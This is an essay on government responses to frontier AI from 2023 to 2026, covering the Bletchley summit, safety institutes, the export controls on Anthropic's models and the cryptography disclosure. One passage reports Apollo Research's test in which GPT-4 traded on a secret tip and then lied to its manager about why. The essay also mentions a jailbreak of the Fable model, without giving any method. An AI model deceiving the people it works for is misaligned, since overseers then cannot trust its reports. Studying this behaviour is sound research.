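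On 24 April Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. They gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of what it would work on. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on infrastructure for such models and on buying AI for public services, and wide adoption might triple the growth of national productivity. Ministers wanted the models to be safe largely so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to use them. They also wanted "sovereign" capabilities. In other words, the government had seen ChatGPT and wanted something like it for Britain. The Franck scientists had expected governments to react to a new weapon in roughly the same way.

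The emphasis changed in May, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on the 24th. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak announced a global summit in June, when policymakers were in a "state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Ministers later told the UK Parliament that the taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. By November officials were describing £100 million, apparently the same money, as funding for safety tests.

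### Who persuaded Sunak

Sunak heard much of the case for worrying about AI from the people building it. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, traces this to Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley and came to Downing Street in 2022. De Zoete told the head of the civil service that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned officials at the White House that the companies could not fully explain how their models behaved or how dangerous the models might be. He arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

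In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of "his own voice", which in Dunn's account could mean Sunak's or Altman's. The demonstration did not involve ChatGPT, which then produced only text.

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, may have suggested the summit. His biographer Sebastian Mallaby told Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, that after ChatGPT came out Hassabis proposed an international discussion on AI safety to Sunak and advised him to invite the Chinese. Mallaby learned this from Sunak's advisers; Hassabis had never mentioned it to him. The advisers had no obvious reason to credit a businessman with their own prime minister's idea, though a biographer has some interest in giving his subject a part in events.

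Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, met the Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart. According to Dunn, officials had been worrying about chatbots going out of control and launching nuclear weapons. Hinton took that risk seriously but was more immediately concerned about persuasion. He pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol just by tweeting, and asked what a superintelligence might get people to do.

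TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the May meeting was friendly until Sunak raised the risks and asked why the three chief executives had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about the signatures in advance, or the two people who spoke to TIME may have conflated two conversations. The joint statement mentions existential threats, so the subject did come up.

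None of these accounts describes Sunak trying ChatGPT himself, as Biden more or less did, but the chatbot is part of the background to nearly all of them. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the reasoning behind it to MPs a week after it ended, in the hearing published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that many of the MPs would have used tools like ChatGPT. GPT-4, the model behind its paid version, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he said that in 2024 companies would release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Spending more on a model generally made it more capable, he explained, but even its makers could not predict what it would be able to do.

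Clifford's listeners knew ChatGPT at first hand, but they had to rely on him and the companies to extrapolate from it. Sunak now extrapolates from ChatGPT in a similar way. He told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that electricity took about 70 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, and he treated this as a sign of how fast jobs might disappear. The comparison is unfair because electricity needed wires to every house, while ChatGPT's users already had the internet. Sunak also now advises Anthropic and Microsoft.

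ChatGPT's release is probably why Britain's prime minister made time for advisers, scientists and company heads in the spring of 2023, but they were the ones who raised extinction, deepfakes and a summit with China.

### What the summit agreed

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) counts 27 visiting governments, which presumably leaves out the host. The signatories agreed that AI carried both short-term and longer-term risks, that the makers of powerful systems were responsible for making them safe, and that governments would work together to identify and reduce the risks. Clifford said that countries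 had disagreed beforehand about what counted as frontier AI, and that the hardest subjects to agree on were open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and the position of countries that would use powerful AI without making it.

The invitation to China had caused a row in Sunak's own party. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). China attended, signed the declaration and joined a meeting of ministers on the second day, but did not join a separate session on testing, to which Sunak had invited only "like-minded" countries.

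The most practical result came from that session, where ten countries and the EU agreed with nine companies that governments should help test new models for the most serious dangers before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten companies because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately. Clifford gave two reasons for involving governments. The first was that companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test models for these dangers properly. The second was that OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious competitor at the time, but would now lose customers with every month it spent testing its next model.

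Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nobody had quarrelled with China over testing. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so the two industries were in "separate universes". This was a reasonable description of chatbots in 2023, but by 2026, Dunn reports, many British businesses, including high-street banks, were using the Chinese model DeepSeek, which falls outside the Bletchley arrangement.

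Delegates also agreed to a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ministers described it to the UK Parliament as a way to build shared understanding of frontier AI, and Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the UN's climate panel. Each country would nominate experts, and the report would summarise research without recommending policy. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

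Neither the declaration nor the testing arrangement was binding. When the MP Dawn Butler asked about the declaration, Clifford replied, "It is not a treaty." He said of the testing arrangement that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Sunak had announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the November agreement differed from the June one.

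People judged the summit very differently. Sunak said its achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, had described a turbulent run-up and complaints about the narrow guest list and the "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks. Afterwards, the institute published a favorable assessment, *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the summit a very good idea and very well executed, apart from Sunak's "silly decision" to interview Elon Musk in public.

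Critics objected more to who had shaped the agenda. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", though she welcomed the late addition of present-day harms. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society groups at a global conversation were American or British. What is now known about Hassabis's and Altman's access to Sunak partly supports Kak's criticism. Her criticism is less accurate about what the industry wanted, because at least one large company disliked the result. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was putting people off AI.

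Whether the summit succeeded depends on what it could have achieved. Clifford said that in the summer he would have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. The United States and China signed a common statement about a technology they were already competing over, eleven months after most people first heard of it. Such agreement is rare, but both countries could sign because the statement required no concessions from them.

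### What the delegates saw

Each round table at the summit opened with some of the taskforce's early work, on subjects such as misuse and whether AI agents could act independently of the people controlling them. In one demonstration, which Clifford described to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, researchers asked a model for advice, varying the hints about the questioner's social class. The model gave less ambitious advice when the questioner seemed to be working class.

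This evidence was curated, but it showed differences between replies that users tend to miss because they see only the answers to their own questions. A teenager who gets sensible advice from a chatbot to train as a plumber cannot know that it would have told a barrister's son to consider engineering. To find the difference, someone has to ask the same question repeatedly and change one detail.

Delegates also saw an experiment by Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for deception. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn described it in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). They set up GPT-4 as a trader at an imaginary investment firm, told it that the firm badly needed better results, and had an imaginary colleague pass on a secret tip about a merger. Although its manager had made clear that insider trading was forbidden, GPT-4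 usually bought the shares, and then usually gave the manager a false reason.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could behave this way without anyone telling it to lie. It is poor evidence of how often a program would do so in a real bank, because the researchers wrote the whole scenario to encourage that behaviour. Emran Mian, the official responsible for the taskforce, admitted to MPs that much of its material had not been peer reviewed. When Butler asked to see the presentations, even in private, he said he would get back to her.

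### The first AI safety institute

Sunak announced in a speech on 26 October (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*) that the taskforce would become the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. He promised that the institute would examine every risk from bias to "the most extreme risks of all". The United States announced its own institute the following week.

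By January 2025, according to TIME, Britain's AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, and had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. Its testers use harmless substitutes to avoid typing secrets into a company's computers. For example, to learn whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, they ask it for detailed help with a safe virus that requires the same skills.

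Its weakness was that it depended on the companies' goodwill. Clifford told MPs in November 2023 that Britain was not asking for models' weights, because testers did not need them. TIME later reported that the government had asked for the weights that summer, that the companies had considered the request a complete nonstarter, and that officials privately admitted it had been a mistake. As a compromise on privacy, the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests, so their staff could not watch and adjust a model to pass. But the institute cannot certify a model as safe, often keeps its findings secret, and has no power to stop a release.

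In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. They said it would no longer focus on bias, so the demonstration about social class would probably now fall outside its work. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the change alongside a deal to use Anthropic's technology in public services. The institute has kept its technical standing. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, in 2026 it was the only body outside America that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release, and within a week it warned that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure.

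Sunak considers this voluntary system a success. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*. The Labour Party, which defeated him in 2024, had promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. But in his 2026 interview with Elliott, Sunak said Labour had largely kept his hands-off approach.

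### An atomic agency for AI

The Franck scientists would have asked whether any of this led to international control, which to them meant inspectors. OpenAI had proposed such a system on 22 May 2023, two days before the Downing Street meeting. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would cover every project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies released them. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual governments could then enforce them.

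Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges members without nuclear weapons to admit them. This system resembles the second of the Franck Report's two methods, which was to let states produce what they liked and account for every pound. Such accounting is harder with software than with uranium, because someone can copy a company's model without leaving the shortfall that stolen nuclear material would.

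OpenAI suggested monitoring computing power and energy instead, since training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which an inspector could perhaps find. The method fails once a company releases a finished model as open source. According to Clifford, opponents regard such a release as "irreversible proliferation".

The Franck Report's other method was to ration the raw material. The Biden administration had begun to do this in October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT's launch, by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. But it acted alone, and against the country whose consent an international agency would most need. Mallaby doubts that the restrictions achieved much and estimates that they delayed China by perhaps two to six months. Goldsmith replied that the aim was only to slow China down, and Mallaby conceded that six months might be enough for a country to repair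 its defences before a rival had an equally dangerous model.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said on 12 June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that only member states could create it. On 18 July Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI, where Guterres repeated his support for a new UN body. China wanted the UN to have a central role, while Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI. The meeting ended without a decision.

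The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had started its own process on AI at its Hiroshima summit in May. That October it published 11 principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, companies should test their systems, report what those systems can and cannot do, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

Guterres appointed an advisory body in October 2023. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The report did not recommend an agency with enforcement powers, but said one might become necessary if the risks grew. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research but are not allowed to prescribe policy.

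| Arrangement | Who takes part | Outside inspection | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic agency and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most of the world's states | Compulsory for treaty members without nuclear weapons | Yes |
| OpenAI's proposal | Every project above a threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including China | No | No |
| Bletchley testing arrangement | Ten countries, the EU and nine companies, without China | Government tests, if companies cooperate | No |
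| G7 code of conduct | Companies that choose to follow it | No | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | Experts on the panel, all UN members in the dialogue | No | No |

The Franck Report assumed that every major power would want international control of the bomb and that only distrust stood in the way. There was plenty of distrust in 2023, and Clifford cited the lack of shared values and security cooperation to explain why China was not in the testing session. But governments also wanted control less than the report had assumed. On the eve of the summit, Perrigo reported, Donelan told technology executives that the biggest risk was missing out on what AI could do for the health service, transport and the climate. A government may accept foreign inspectors if it fears losing its cities, but ChatGPT had given ministers much better evidence for the benefits Donelan hoped for than for a danger on that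 scale.

Compared with the response to the atomic bomb, 2023 does not look like an unusual failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima, when the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, and it has never controlled either country's weapons.

### From Seoul to the Paris Call

The Seoul summit of May 2024 went further than Bletchley by getting sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, to promise not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they considered intolerable. Each company would define that level itself, however. Governments agreed to link their new safety institutes into a network. Bengio's panel published an interim version of its report in time for the meeting and the full version, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025.

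France left the word "safety" out of the name of its February 2025 summit, the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. Fifteen months earlier, Britain had persuaded both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley declaration. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI.

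All three countries endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration relied on voluntary cooperation. According to Elliott, Sunak, by then out of office, appeared at the summit with David Lammy, a British minister, to promote Britain to AI leaders.

In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

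Two weeks later Guterres asked governments to agree on a global framework for AI within a year, this time with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had pointed out in June 2023 that only governments can create it.

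## Cases where officials saw evidence that the public could not try

Twice in 2026 the US government acted against a danger from AI because of evidence that few people outside companies and government had seen. In June it forced Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. In December it told the operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption. Officials had also relied on private demonstrations and expert arguments before ChatGPT and during 2023, with very mixed results.

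### Two cases from before ChatGPT

In 2021 OpenAI sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show lawmakers DALL-E, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions and that the public could not yet use. The New York Times mentions the showing as an example of OpenAI's early contact with regulators and reports no result. Congress passed no law to regulate image generators in the following year, although Yvette Clarke had introduced a bill on labelling deepfakes in 2019. The best-known DALL-E pictures were of armchairs shaped like avocados, which did not obviously suggest a threat.

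In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Biden administration's Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train large AI models, and of equipment for making such chips. Security officials and outside experts had argued that China could use the chips to develop weapons, plan military operations and improve surveillance. The decision did not depend on anyone trying or watching an AI program. The rules were binding and came at considerable cost to American chip companies. The department already had the power to control exports, so it did not have to wait for Congress, but its speed is hard to measure because the argument for the rules had built up gradually.

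### Biological risk in 2023

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, once carried a small black box of test tubes onto the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI might help terrorists. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the tubes held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande told a Senate forum in December 2023 that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing models for AI developers since February, partly through controlled experiments (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023).

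Anthropic also briefed government officials. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July 2023 that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps towards a biological attack, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing steps within two or three years. Fox News quoted him as saying that all the officials Anthropic had briefed "found the results disquieting". The hearing came just after the seven companies made their voluntary commitments at the White House (Washington Times, 2023).

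Officials could hardly have learned this by trying ChatGPT. Someone who asked it about viruses would have needed a biologist to say whether the answer was correct and whether it went beyond a textbook. The test tubes made the danger vivid, but they did not answer the most important question, which was whether a chatbot could help people who, unlike Casagrande, lacked the training to recognise a good recipe. Amodei also forecast abilities well beyond those of the existing tools.

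Biden's executive order came three months after Amodei's testimony and eight months after Gryphon began its tests. Besides the reporting rules that singled out biological risk, it required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

The briefings plausibly influenced these clauses, but the evidence for a link is weak. RAND staff had also sent the White House recommendations, and Bloomberg Law published the story of the test tubes nine months after Biden signed the order, so the story alone is not enough to show that officials saw them before he signed it. Still, few people would have thought of screening DNA orders from ordinary use of a chatbot, so some form of expert evidence almost certainly influenced that part of the order.

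### The models withdrawn in June 2026

Trump signed his own order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, after postponing a ceremony in May, according to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026). The order planned a clearinghouse where companies and government could share information about software flaws, and a framework for officials to review frontier models before release. Just Security stressed that both were voluntary and that the order ruled out compulsory licensing.

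The order was mainly about cybersecurity (Brennan Center, 2026), and the evidence behind it was most likely Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had proved able to overcome some existing cyber defences. Anthropic had been working with officials on a controlled release, which gave those officials some chance to learn about the model before the public did.

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented. Anthropic now needed permission before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or to Fable, the version it had released to the public days earlier. Anthropic could not easily sort its customers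 by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to provide information about security flaws in software. Amazon told Anthropic first. The Irish Times, carrying a Financial Times report, reported in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the matter with US officials on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Department issued the letter the same day and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so Jassy had little obvious reason to want its products shut down. People familiar with the conversation said he was worried about frontier models in general.

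The evidence looks thin for such a drastic step. Agencies within the same department had tested Fable and approved it shortly before its release. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and argued that rival models could do the same things. A cybersecurity executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not meant for attacking anyone. The letter did not apply to OpenAI or Google, though Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said that the government should expect similar abilities from their models and that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks.

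A senior administration official had a different complaint, telling Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the export controls on itself by responding recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, officials were reacting to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the flaw.

The officials may also have had political motives. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court after declaring it a risk to the military's supply chain, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cited the episode as proof that his department had been right to drop the company. The administration said the disputes were unrelated, but this is hard to judge because, as Just Security pointed out, it had not published the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. The head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that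 other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Fable's early users had a few days to try the model, but they could not examine Amazon's report or the government's reading of it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test and no agreed threshold for danger. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added safeguards, but it was not clear which changes had satisfied officials.

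The secrecy continued when the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. The Center for American Progress says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. After what happened in June, a company might indeed hesitate to refuse a test.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

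Cryptography keeps data private and lets computers verify whom they are dealing with. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a faster way to solve one can weaken systems worldwide at once. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and kept their methods secret, according to the joint statement Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December.

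Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American networks, had publicly urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

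The warning sped up an existing plan. Trump had signed an order in June giving agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI made a firmer change than any the NSA advised, moving their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its 2030 target for the highest-priority systems.

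The companies would not say exactly when they had made the discoveries, so it is unclear how quickly the government acted. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October and Google in November, both at the NSA's request. If Anthropic's pause followed its disclosure, officials knew for at least a month before they issued a public warning. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for such research and give the agency a first look at important results.

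Outsiders had to take the finding on trust. The best public confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". But he had learned of it from his American partners through classified channels and would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The two companies' separate work also gives the finding some support, though they did not say whether they had found the same weakness.

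The public reacted to the missing information. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that "we were briefed on something" and advised people to assume that it affected RSA and elliptic curves, the two most familiar families of encryption. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin's price plunged, and by Saturday an American official was assuring Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "people don't need to hoard food" (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

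In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) blames the confusion on the silence of the experts who could have explained the problem, and wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. But attackers might learn something even from a careful explanation, and nobody can repair the world's encryption in a week.

Anthropic had been more open about less serious findings in July 2026, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The paper described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could let any cryptographer check the work. Far fewer people could check the December findings.

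### What the effective cases have in common

| Case | What officials had | What the government did | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, 2021 | A showing by OpenAI | Nothing visible | No action |
| Chip exports, 2022 | Expert and security arguments | Imposed binding export rules | No clear starting date |
| Biological risk, 2023 | Private tests and briefings | Added clauses to an executive order | Perhaps three to eight months |
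| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Imposed binding controls, then lifted them | Apparently the same day |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Weaknesses the companies kept secret | Advised a faster switch | Probably at least a month |

In each case where the government acted, someone had linked the technology to a specific harm, such as a pandemic or a break-in, and had reached officials who could respond without a new law. Neither was true of DALL-E. It is hard to say whether the evidence or the audience mattered more, because the cases differed in both. Altman's demonstrations to Congress in 2023 suggest that the audience matters a good deal, since, like DALL-E's, they were given to lawmakers and led to no general law, even with ChatGPT in the news every day.

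The letter to Anthropic, the fastest and harshest action, came after the government's own testers had approved the model. Expert checking was evidently not needed to reach this decision, which lasted 18 days, but it might have produced a better or at least longer-lasting one. In December the agencies had evidence that British officials also considered valid, and they chose a milder response with a clear technical purpose.

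Five cases are too few to prove much, and they are not a fair sample, because private briefings that change nothing rarely get into the news. The known cases therefore probably make private evidence look more effective than it usually is. The delegates at Bletchley also saw demonstrations that experts had chosen, and they signed a non-binding declaration.

The private evidence that officials saw in 2026 probably persuaded them partly because they had years of hands-on experience with AI. Chatbots had by then been widely available for more than three years, and many officials had presumably used one at work. They had also seen AI advance in public. The agencies' joint statement of 2 December began its case with the fact that frontier models had solved some previously unsolved problems in mathematics. After that, a report that a model had found a flaw in encryption was easy to believe. An official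 who heard the same report in 2021 might have asked for much more proof.

That explanation does not fit the chip rules, because hardly any officials had used a capable chatbot in October 2022. But the officials behind the rules had years of experience with export controls and China's military ambitions, so they could follow an argument about chips without first being impressed by a program.

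## How much of the 2023 response ChatGPT caused

The American chip rules came out before ChatGPT, so governments could evidently act on AI without a public demonstration, and some of what they did in 2023 might have happened anyway. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) points out that some governments had made AI regulation a priority long before the launch.

How much of the 2023 response ChatGPT caused depends on what one imagines happening without it. If no company had offered the public a capable chatbot, AI policy in 2023 would probably have looked much as it did in 2022. But OpenAI was already testing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If OpenAI had only skipped ChatGPT's November release, governments might have been just as surprised that spring.

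### What was already under way

American politicians had been working on AI for several years before ChatGPT's release. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) that the House had an AI caucus from 2017 and the Senate from 2019, and that state legislatures considered nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed 129 state legislators in the winter before ChatGPT's launch year and found broad support for AI policy in both parties. Only about 2% of the legislators they invited took part, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

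| Where | Before 30 November 2022 | What changed afterwards | Link to ChatGPT in the record | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | AI caucuses; bills on privacy and deepfakes | Hearings, closed forums and about twice as many bills | Senators named it and had tried it | No general AI law |
| White House | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights; work on the NIST framework | Company promises, then an executive order | Biden watched it at work, and advisers cited it | No order since January 2025; promises without enforcement |
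| European Union | Draft AI Act; talks on general-purpose AI | Duties for model makers in the law itself | The law's original drafter blamed it for the rush | Duties in force, with fines possible since August |
| Italy | EU privacy law | A temporary block, later a fine | The order was about ChatGPT | Service available; no fine, after a court ruling |
| Britain | Plans to rely on existing regulators | A taskforce, a summit and a safety institute | Ministers cited it when they funded the taskforce | Institute at work under a new name; no general AI law |
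| China | Rules on algorithms and synthetic media | Rules on generative AI | Regulators reportedly told companies not to offer it | Rules in force; no general AI law |

People mentioned ChatGPT in all of these cases, but that alone is weak evidence of cause, because in 2023 it was the obvious example in discussions of AI. The EU's drafts are better evidence because they record what legislators intended before and after the launch. No similar record shows what Biden's executive order would have contained without ChatGPT.

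### Which results lasted

ChatGPT seems to have had its most lasting effect in the EU, where legislators could add new duties to a bill they already meant to pass. Biden's executive order lasted only until January 2025, and the Bletchley Declaration was not binding. These three cases suggest that a burst of public attention has lasting results when legislators are already drafting a law, and few when it leads only to executive action or a summit.

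Several other cases don't fit. Britain's AI Safety Institute came from executive action and survived a change of government, though with a narrower task. Its American counterpart also survived and, as Jacobson and colleagues note, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California passed its law on frontier models in 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, with the same threshold as the order Trump had revoked. China's rules on generative AI never went through a legislature and are still in force.

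Whether a measure lasted probably depended less on whether a draft existed before ChatGPT's release than on how easily later officials could undo it and whether they wanted to. Trump could cancel Biden's order with a signature. Removing the EU's duties for model makers would require a new law approved by both Parliament and the Council, and their July 2026 amendments left those duties in place. The same party has governed China throughout.

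Having a draft did help lawmakers move faster. The European Parliament adopted its rules for foundation models six and a half months after ChatGPT came out, because the rest of the draft law and the procedure for passing it already existed. Congress had many separate bills but no text that its leaders had agreed to pass.

### Local officials before and after the launch

The best evidence on officials' opinions comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, a survey that happened to run before and after the launch. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships the same questions in spring 2022 and in May and June 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents and received 524 complete responses in the first wave and 504 in the second.

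| Share of officials | 2022 | 2023 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Expect AI's effect on the US up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% | −15 |

The rise in support for regulation is too large to be sampling error. For two simple random samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 524 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 504), or about 2.9 percentage points, so the true rise very likely lies between about 12 and 24 points. A change in party mix does not explain it either, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans than the first (59% against 55%), and Republicans are less keen on regulation.

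It is less certain that Republicans moved further than Democrats. Hatz and colleagues also ran a regression model that adjusted for the officials' age, education and party and for the kind of place they governed. The overall rise remained after these adjustments, but the gap between the two parties' increases was small enough that it could be due to chance.

By 2023, more officials wanted the government to regulate AI, but their more specific opinions changed little. Hatz and colleagues' main analysis showed no statistically significant change in the effects officials expected AI to have on their communities or the country between 2025 and 2050, or in their support for particular policies, such as a tax on robots or stronger antitrust law.

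Two features of the study probably exaggerate this contrast. Each official saw only five of the 15 questions about particular policies, so about 170 people in each wave answered each one, too few to detect a moderate change. Hatz and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as a neutral answer in their main analysis. When they instead estimated what those people would have answered, they found that officials had become significantly more pessimistic about AI's effects on the economy, democracy and misinformation.

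These figures don't measure how much of the change ChatGPT caused. Different people answered each wave of the survey, so it cannot show whether any individual official changed their mind. Some of the difference may come from who chose to reply, since a survey about AI probably appealed to different officials in May 2023 than a year earlier.

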